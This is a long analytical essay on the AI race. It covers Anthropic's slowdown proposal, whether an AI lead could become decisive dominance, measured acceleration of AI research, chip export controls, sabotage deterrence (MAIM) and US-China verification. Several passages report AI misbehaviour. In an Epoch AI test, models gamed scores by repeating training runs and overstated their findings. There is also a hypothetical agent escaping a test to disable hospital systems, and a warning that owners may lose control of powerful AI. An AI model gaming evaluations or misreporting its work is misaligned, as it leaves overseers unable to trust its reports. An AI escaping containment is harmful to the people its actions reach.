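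Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can't easily check how much it would have earned otherwise. Amodei also concedes that leading creates a tension, because the company in front has more influence over the others' safety practices but also makes the whole field move faster.

Whether a slowdown helps the leader depends on how it works. Suppose a follower needs three months at full speed to reach the leader's present level. If a rule holds both companies to half speed, the follower will need six months, and the leader can sell the better model for twice as long. If the rule instead forbids anyone to go beyond a certain capability until evaluators confirm that it is safe, the leader has to wait at the limit while the follower catches up. Amodei's September essay includes elements of both, asking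 for limits on the rate of progress and enough time to confirm that safeguards work.

Amodei also promises that coordinated pacing would not require "sacrificing commercial advantage". This promise reassures companies that might otherwise refuse, but it supports Karpf's suspicion that the plan would preserve the existing order.

The followers' reactions are evidence against this. Altman and Musk both welcomed the proposal, though their companies had less to gain from freezing Anthropic's position. But public support is easy to give, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that putting the agreement into practice is harder.

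In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader may pause for a selfish reason and still reduce the danger. The charge that Anthropic is self-interested is therefore a better reason to keep it from writing the rules than to reject a slowdown. Karpf wants government to write them, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

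## Whether a lead in AI would become lasting dominance

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea into debates about AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he defined it as having enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination.

A market lead is far weaker than dominance. Anthropic had the top-ranked model in November 2026 and could charge more for it, but it couldn't make OpenAI or Google obey. Ordinary military superiority also falls short of dominance. American forces took Baghdad within a month in 2003, but the United States still couldn't dictate policy to Moscow or Beijing.

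The nearest historical example of such a lead is the American nuclear monopoly, which wasn't decisive. From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. It had few of them at first, and they didn't stop the Soviet Union from taking control of much of eastern Europe.

Bostrom thought that much would depend on how fast AI improved. If it went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, one project would probably finish before any other had started. If the change took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time. If it took several months, either outcome would be possible, and the best Chinese models are currently three to seven months behind the leading models.

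The argument that the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage has four premises:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. The leader has the best AI for research, so it pulls further ahead.
3. The leader can turn better AI into military or economic power.
4. Rivals can't catch up or retaliate in time.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion only a 24% chance.

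### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's test results, computing power and staffing, including data on unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

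The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the test scores. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

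Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. That makes it less likely that their expectations biased their findings.

OpenAI's figures also show an acceleration, but its cause is less clear. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower loss is better. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this loss for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

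Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

AI may not have caused the break. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before fixing the problem. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described one model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A backlog of human work could therefore explain much of the sudden fall.

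A sevenfold change in loss also doesn't mean that capabilities are growing seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

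Reinforcement learning could also account for some of the speed-up at Anthropic, as the blogger nostalgebraist argued in a note added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's assessment came out. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason step by step. AI agents weren't yet good enough to have caused that. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in late 2025, so Anthropic may have been getting the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

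METR's account is partly compatible with this. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

### What AI can and can't do in research

Research involves choosing a problem, designing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design and interpret experiments. The model being tested described an experiment, and a separate AI agent wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The model then planned the next experiment. For each of eight tasks, such as choosing training data, the model had 40 hours of computing time on one H100 chip.

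The researchers compared each model with the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, so it could match the experts' results with about 43% of the computing time. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The models' efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final results, the best the AI models could reach, improved much more slowly. It doubled about every 15 months over the whole period and didn't accelerate, even though the models were getting to good results sooner.

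None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. That isn't strong evidence that AI can't invent, because the human experts didn't invent any either, and forty hours on one chip may be too little time for anyone to do so.

Each task also had a clear score, which most research lacks. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant.

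AI is weaker at choosing what to work on. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, gave models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and measured how often the models preferred the same one as experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimate for human researchers was 77%.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's test of the whole AI R&D process at once. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a better training method, then compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

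Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reports overstated what they had found. People would have to check such work closely, which would use up some of the time saved. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that appeared to know the human method already, did better but still didn't match its results. The test covered only one invention, so it can't establish how often AI would succeed on others.

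These results can all be true. Much of AI research is coding, fixing errors and tuning existing methods. AI could double the overall pace by speeding up that work while people still supplied most of the new ideas. There is therefore good evidence that AI speeds up research, but much less evidence that it could carry on the research alone.

### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

A one-off doubling of speed wouldn't stop rivals from catching up with the leader, but recursive self-improvement could if each improvement made the next one larger.

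Suppose one advance raises a model's capability by 10 points, and the improved model then finds the next advance. If each advance is 80% as large as the last, the gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and their total stays below 50. If each is 20% larger than the last, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and they keep growing until something else stops them.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the process into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. The second stage can fail if there aren't enough chips to run all the experiments that AI researchers think of.

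METR's findings made Davidson much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. Anthropic got a twofold speed-up without running short of chips, which counts against the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, though a shortage could still appear later. METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. Britain's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

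Some new methods also work well only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a method that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large one four times as efficient. Davidson expects this dependence on scale to be only a small obstacle to runaway progress. It could matter more to the gap between competitors, because a follower with few chips might gain little from copying such a method.

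### How a six-month lead grows or shrinks

A lead in AI can shrink even as the leader's progress speeds up, because followers can also use AI in their research and copy what the leader has done.

In this example, one unit is a month of progress at the old pace, and the leader starts six units ahead. Each month the follower copies a fixed share, *c*, of the gap, and both sides add their own research. The new gap is the old gap × (1 − *c*), plus the leader's pace minus the follower's pace. The table shows the gap after a year when the leader works at twice the old pace.

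| Follower's pace | Share of gap copied each month | Gap after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 18 |
| 1 | 10% | 8.9 |
| 1 | 20% | 5.1 |
| 1.5 | 0% | 12 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 5.3 |
| 2 | 0% | 6 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.7 |

If the follower copies nothing, a leader that is twice as fast triples its lead in a year. If the follower copies 10% of the lead each month, the lead levels off at 10 units, because the follower then copies one unit a month, cancelling the lead's growth. If the follower copies more than about 17% a month, the lead shrinks from the start.

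A lead in time can also shrink while the lead in capability stays the same. If both sides double their pace and neither copies the other, the gap stays at six units, but the follower now needs only three months to reach the leader's current level.

Recursive self-improvement could have the opposite effect. Suppose the leader progressed by six units in the last half-year, and will progress by 12 in the next and 24 in the one after. The follower makes the same progress six months later. It stays six months behind, but the gap in capability grows from six units to 12 and then 24. A leader could gain a great deal of power this way even if its lead in time stayed the same.

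So far, American AI companies haven't held lasting leads over one another. OpenAI sped up in 2024 and led the field for a while, but nostalgebraist notes that Anthropic did the same later and caught up. Neither company's AI was doing much research when OpenAI pulled ahead, so this is only weak evidence about a future in which AI does most of the research.

The case for a growing American lead over China rests mainly on chips. Anthropic's May policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that a developer with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. Anthropic expects this advantage to compound into "a durable lead in AI itself" as AI takes over more of the research.

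Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. To do so, they would have to stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, and curb distillation. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's output of computing power will be 2% of Nvidia's in 2027, down from 4% in 2026.

But Anthropic also says that Chinese developers have stayed close largely through those same loopholes and distillation. In the example's terms, *c* has been high. Its forecast therefore depends both on how fast AI speeds up research and on whether governments can enforce the restrictions.

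Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, thinks the American lead could be short-lived because it depends on computing power, which China is determined to match. The chip figures favour Anthropic for the next two years, but they are little help in predicting the next ten.

Even the favourable scenario in Anthropic's paper falls short of a decisive strategic advantage. The company expects the contest to continue and rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good.

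### How better AI becomes power

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what a country would lead in, by how much and for how long. One country could have the best model for mathematics while another has more robots in its factories and more AI in its hospitals. A country whose model scores higher on tests would also still have to find the minerals, build the factories, train the soldiers and move the equipment to the war before it could fight with drones.

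Bauschard judges an advantage by whether it changes what one side can do to the other. For example, it would matter a great deal if the United States couldn't detect or recover from Chinese cyberattacks on its weapons, but a one-place rise in a general ranking might change nothing.

Anthropic writes that when a model becomes better at finding software flaws, choosing targets or coordinating drone swarms, the government that controls it can deploy the new military ability "in weeks, not years".

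Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and it mainly changed communications, transport and logistics rather than producing dramatic new weapons.

Organisations have to change before they can use a technology well. Ding cites a team of three OpenAI engineers who built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and they had to redesign their jobs around supervising AI agents. An army would have to make such changes across hundreds of thousands of people.

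Ding also doubts that China would put an equally good model to use faster than the United States would. Chinese businesses, for instance, adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. If Ding is right, a lead of a few months matters less than using AI well, and the United States may be better at that too.

The history could be a poor guide if AI improves very quickly. One reader replied that Ding dismisses this possibility, giving it only a single sentence. Advanced AI might help redesign factories and retrain their staff, which electricity couldn't do.

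"Weeks, not years" is believable for cyberattacks and for defence against them, but much less so for weapons that someone has to manufacture. Hacking needs no new factories, and AI has already changed it quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding software flaws. That month the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs as in an average month of 2025. Goldstein mentions reports in June that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency to carry out offensive cyber operations.

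Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts that AGI could act much faster than people but expects opponents on the battlefield to adapt to its speed, just as they avoid being predictable to a cleverer enemy. When a weapon gives one side a large advantage, the other side makes it their main target. In Ukraine, for example, both sides answered drones with jamming equipment and simple nets.

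Wars between advanced armies involve so much firepower that few systems survive for long. A military with AGI would therefore have to replace drones and other equipment constantly, and its factories' output would limit how much it could use its speed. Weisiger expects AGI's advantage to be largest against weak armies and smaller against advanced ones, which would already get many of the benefits of speed from less capable AI.

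Economic dominance would probably take longer still. If two economies start at the same size, and AI raises one's growth to 10% a year while the other grows at 3%, the faster-growing economy will be 39% larger after five years. It will take more than ten years to become twice as large, which leaves the other country a long time to copy the technology.

### Whether rivals could still retaliate

Nuclear deterrence is the strongest objection to the idea that a leader in AI could impose its will on everyone. Weisiger argues that AGI wouldn't protect a country from nuclear weapons as long as they are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop. If one successful retaliatory strike would do intolerable damage, no rational government would try to destroy a rival's arsenal.

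To see how reliable such an attack would have to be, suppose a rival has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers left on average | Chance that none are left |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even at 99.9%, the attacker would face a one-in-ten chance that at least one launcher survived.

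The case that AI could threaten nuclear forces depends on the launchers' chances of survival not being independent. If an attacker disabled the system that passes on launch orders, it could stop all 100 launchers at once without finding any. Alternatively, AI might combine satellite images, radio signals and other data so well that no launcher could stay hidden. Weisiger lists a fully disarming cyberattack and the exposure of an arsenal's location among the "wonder-weapons" that people imagine AGI producing. Goldstein warns that self-improving AI could find ways into heavily defended military networks and breach command-and-control systems.

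Weisiger argues that militaries can counter the cyber threat by physically separating critical computers from outside networks, and that AGI would have no reliable way across the gap. But the Stuxnet virus crossed such a gap, probably on a USB drive, and damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2010.

An attack on a nuclear arsenal would be much harder than Stuxnet, because it would have to work everywhere at once. The attacker couldn't rehearse it on the real system without risking discovery, and a single submarine with authority to fire on its own could defeat it. AI might make such an attack possible, but a government would need extraordinary confidence in its AI to try.

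The rival would have time to react as well, unless the leader's progress in AI was very fast or well hidden. It could build more launchers, let more commanders fire without orders from the capital, or plan to launch as soon as it detected an attack. These steps would preserve its ability to retaliate, but they would also make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

Weisiger adds that military victory doesn't guarantee political control. The United States had more than enough force in Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't impose the governments it wanted. Nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents that had no nuclear weapons.

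This argument may not hold for advanced AI. Occupying armies and authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish others, and those people can refuse, desert or change sides. Anthropic's paper warns that AI could do this work instead and allow repression on a far greater scale. A leader that could automate an occupation would escape one of the limits that defeated earlier powers, though it would still have to win the war first.

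Bauschard questions whether a government would remain in control of such an AI. A system powerful enough to overcome nuclear deterrence, industry and political resistance would also be hard for its owners to restrain. The decisive strategic advantage might therefore not go to the country that built it.

Rivals may also act before they know whether a lead will last. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the lead became permanent. Even if Washington saw a 24-month lead as a margin of safety, Beijing might see it as a reason to act soon.

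## How states hold a rival back or come to terms with it

A government that fears falling behind in AI can slow its rival down, threaten it or make an agreement with it. So far the United States has mainly tried to slow China down, by restricting its access to chips and to the answers of American models.

### Keeping American chips from Chinese developers

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the policy has changed course several times. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, recounts the changes. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Four months later the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule, but it didn't formally withdraw most of it until November 2026.

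Controls on chip shipments did not stop a Chinese company from renting Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and using them over the internet. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, including their foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s, less than 1% of the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. Linked data centres count together, so an operator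 can't avoid the rule by spreading the chips over several buildings.

Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. Officials fear that chips sent to those countries will end up in China.

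### Whether the controls slow China or help it catch up

The best evidence that the controls work comes from the companies they affect. The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. A company may exaggerate the harm from a rule it dislikes, but Huawei's small output makes the forecast plausible.

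Smuggling also weakens the controls. According to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang told senators on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips.

There is also evidence that China is replacing American chips with its own. Beijing has limited imports of Nvidia's H200, and in December DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). But running a model for users demands less of chips than training a new frontier model, which needs many thousands of them to work together for weeks.

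A ban on chip exports to China can both reduce its supply of computing power and speed up the growth of its chip industry, because the two effects work at different speeds. Suppose China can import 100 units of computing power a year and makes 20 itself. While foreign chips compete with Chinese ones, China's own output grows by 20% a year. A ban ends the imports, but it also guarantees customers for Chinese chip makers, whose output then grows by 60% a year.

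| Year | New computing power with imports | New computing power under a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 20 |
| 3 | 129 | 51 |
| 5 | 141 | 131 |
| 6 | 150 | 210 |

In this example, the ban reduces China's yearly supply for five years and increases it from the sixth year on. A government might accept that if it expected AGI within five years, but might not if it expected a long contest. There is little sign yet of the later increase. In the estimate that Anthropic cites, Huawei falls further behind Nvidia between 2026 and 2027.

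Chip controls can also make the race safer or more dangerous. In the 2013 race model, where the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 gave a safety level of 0.4. If controls increase only the lead, to 0.3, the safety level rises to 0.6. But if they also increase enmity to 0.9, the safety level falls to 0.33, and the race is more dangerous than before. The complaint in *Qiushi* that export controls have destroyed trust suggests that they do increase enmity, though Beijing has an obvious interest in making the complaint.

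Washington could also offer to relax its chip export controls in return for limits on dangerous AI work, which would give Beijing a reason to accept those limits. If the controls stayed in place whatever China did, they would only encourage it to make its own chips.

### Stopping a rival from copying answers

Distillation lets a follower gain from a leader's research without seeing its code or weights. The follower sends the stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

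This is cheap compared with original research. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, 16 million answers would total 16 billion tokens, which would cost $640,000 at OpenAI's current price for GPT-6.2 Astra's output.

A developer can make its model harder to copy by checking customers' identities, closing accounts that send suspicious patterns of questions, and showing only a summary of the model's reasoning. These measures also inconvenience honest customers. A determined copier can still open new accounts or buy access through a reseller, and the developer can't completely hide the model's answers while selling them.

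Chip controls slow a follower's own progress, while measures against distillation reduce how much it can copy. In the earlier example of a six-month lead, a half-speed follower that copied 20% of the gap each month was 5.1 units behind after a year. Cutting that share to 10% left it 8.9 units behind. A follower that can copy less has more reason to invest in original research, so limits on copying can also encourage substitution.

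### The threat to sabotage a rival's AI

A state that can't keep up in a race might threaten to stop the leader from finishing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a system of such threats called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed Scale AI at the time.

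Under MAIM, no state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals would begin with covert sabotage and could move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, finally, attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim could destroy the attacker in return. But MAIM relies on prevention, not retaliation. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, points out that sabotage can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

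The proposal assumes that rivals can see a bid for dominance coming, that sabotage can stop it, and that the fighting will stay limited. Critics have questioned all of these assumptions.

### Whether rivals would see the bid coming

Deterrence needs a red line, an action that both sides know will bring a response. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research with full autonomy. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. They also think security at most AI companies is lax enough for foreign spies to follow the work.

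The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop such development much earlier, doubts that anyone could monitor this line. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that AI takes over research gradually, so there may never be a moment that clearly justifies an attack. A model built for ordinary programming may also prove good at AI research. Even its developers can't reliably predict its abilities, which can grow after training.

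METR's work at Anthropic supports this objection. Even with the company's cooperation, METR could only roughly estimate the speed-up in AI development. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge something similar from the outside.

False alarms are common when the event being watched for is rare. Suppose one foreign project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and a spy service detects 90% of real bids but also flags 10% of ordinary projects. About two thirds of its alarms would be false.

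Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line doesn't have to be precise. Nobody knows exactly which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a military response, yet no rival has taken the grid down. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a gradual change in who does the research is harder to recognize than a nationwide blackout. They argue more convincingly that states could agree on earlier red lines once they had some way to inspect each other.

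### Whether sabotage would stop it

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier AI is easy to damage. It depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in a few large buildings, and on supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Employees' complaints about security at OpenAI give some support to the claim that spies and hackers could get in.

Sabotage may only delay a rival's AI project. MIRI notes that developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to the last good one after an attack. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have hit. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both projects continued at a slower pace.

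Whether the prospect of sabotage is enough to deter a state depends on how much the state values dominance. Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 100 to the state, the project costs 10, and giving up is worth 0. If *q* is the chance that sabotage stops the project, the bid has an expected value of 100(1 − *q*) − 10. Sabotage therefore deters the state only if its chance of working is above 90%.

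If the rival also responds with wider attacks that do 50 units of damage to the state, the bid is worth 100(1 − *q*) − 60, and sabotage has to work only 40% of the time to deter the bid. So the less reliable sabotage is, the more the threat depends on punishing the other side. MIRI considers punishment much more dangerous than only denying the other side the prize.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. That state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow it down, and it might choose safer research methods to avoid an attack. This is a more modest claim than saying that MAIM deters states. The delay helps only if governments use the time to reach an agreement or make AI safer.

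### Whether the conflict would stay limited

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that a state could deter its rival from sabotage. A 2018 American policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If so, their threat to attack a data centre wouldn't be believable.

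Better computer security could make the problem worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM. A state that feared permanent domination might attack anyway, and a known series of steps would at least give both sides time to talk. They regard the bid for dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. But two governments may disagree about which projects are bids for dominance, and a doctrine that justifies sabotage could make an attack on a harmless project more likely.

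The leader also has less reason than the follower to accept MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could instead protect its data centres, hide its progress and threaten massive retaliation for any attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat much of that protection as a sign of hostile intent. This is the security dilemma again, because the same defences can protect either ordinary work or a bid for dominance.

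Other researchers want to make coming second less frightening. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience, drawing on the methods that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

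The earlier example of two governments deciding whether to speed up shows why resilience could help. Each held back only if it saw less than a one-in-three chance that its rival would speed up. If better defences raised a government's result from 0 to 3 when it alone held back, it would hold back as long as it saw that chance as less than two in three. Resilience doesn't require either side to attack or trust the other, but it would help less if superintelligence could overcome any defence.

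### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not yet agreed to limit it. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

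Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, but that meeting produced less in writing. Thorbecke reports Trump's and China's accounts of the meeting, and Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports the account of Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary.

| Month | What the leaders agreed | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| September | A dialogue on risks and benefits | Written statements from both governments |
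| September | A channel for AI incidents | Written statements from both governments |
| November | Some "joint guardrails" are needed | Trump's remarks, without details |
| November | AI should stay "always under human control" | China's account |
| November | Humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's remarks, but no written statement |

The last point would be the most important if both governments confirmed it. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. Bessent's version is much broader, but without a text, nobody can tell whether it would cover a drone that chooses its own targets after a person launches it.

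Trump rejected closer cooperation with China on AI in September, just after the Washington summit. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He also said that people who wanted to put the brakes on AI were trying to stop American progress. Three days later he again cited the American lead when he promised never to "stifle" the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*).

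A lead is a good reason not to share technology but a weaker reason to refuse limits, since limits needn't reveal how either side builds its models. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a confident leader is more willing to pause than the follower. Trump's position makes more sense given that he compared warnings of an AI catastrophe to "hoaxes" the same day, because a government that expects no disaster has little reason to slow down to prevent one.

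Rival states can cooperate in some ways without slowing AI development. In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that both countries want to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and supply chains. They think the United States could cooperate on this without trusting China or sharing its frontier models.

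If a Chinese company's AI agent escaped from a test and shut down an American hospital's computers, Washington would have to decide quickly whether Beijing had ordered an attack. Beijing could use the incident channel to explain the accident, which could prevent retaliation, but it would give the same explanation if it had ordered the attack. The message is therefore most useful if it includes technical details that Washington can check, such as which accounts the agent used and how to shut it down.

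A communication channel between rival states also works only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need to establish a habit of talking before an emergency occurs.

### What the two governments would have to verify

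A limit on AI development would need much more checking than an agreement to talk would. Each government would want to know how many chips the other has, where they are, and whether anyone is using them to train a forbidden model. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to check this, which could add to what satellites already show.

| Question | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing power does a site have? | Satellite photographs | The estimates are rough, and small sites are easy to miss |
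| Where is a particular chip? | Location checks built into the chip | They don't show what the chip is doing |
| Has anyone added or removed chips? | Inspections and tamper-evident cameras | The host government has to allow them |
| What are the chips doing? | AI verifiers that examine code and commands on site | Both governments have to trust the verifier |

A check on a chip's location can use the speed of light. A computer at a known place sends the chip a coded message that only that chip can answer. If the reply comes back within two thousandths of a second, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the computer, because no signal could have travelled further and returned in that time.

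American chip makers could build this into the chips they export, but Huawei would do so only if the Chinese government agreed. Export controls that push China to use its own chips could therefore make a later agreement harder to verify.

An AI verifier would address the fear of spying. A human inspector who read a company's training code might remember its secrets, while a verifier could examine the code inside the building and report only whether the site was following the rules. The technology is still speculative, and each government would have to make sure that the other hadn't tampered with the verifier or shown it false data.

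Verification can also conflict with deterrence. A precise list of a country's data centres would reassure its rival, but would also give it targets for sabotage. A government that expected an attack would have good reason to leave some sites out.

Inspectors could enforce a limit on AI training without finding every chip. Suppose an agreement bans any model that takes 100,000 chips three months to train. A secret site with 10,000 chips would need 30 months, so inspectors would have a long time to find it. But if a new method needed only a tenth of the computing power, the site could finish in three months. To keep the limit effective, inspectors would have to know about improvements in training methods, which companies and governments have strong reasons to keep secret.

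## What it means to anticipate a rival, and what game theory allows

Chip controls, threats of sabotage and agreements all depend on guesses about what the other side will do next. A government with the best AI might hope to replace those guesses with predictions, and so stay ahead of rivals that hide, bluff and change course. That hope covers four abilities that people often run together:

1. Forecasting events means estimating how likely something is, such as a blockade of Taiwan in the next year.
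2. Opponent modelling means building a description of how a particular rival decides, in order to predict its next move.
3. Learning the plan means finding out what the rival has actually decided, usually by spying.
4. Planning without prediction means choosing a course of action that works well whatever the rival does.

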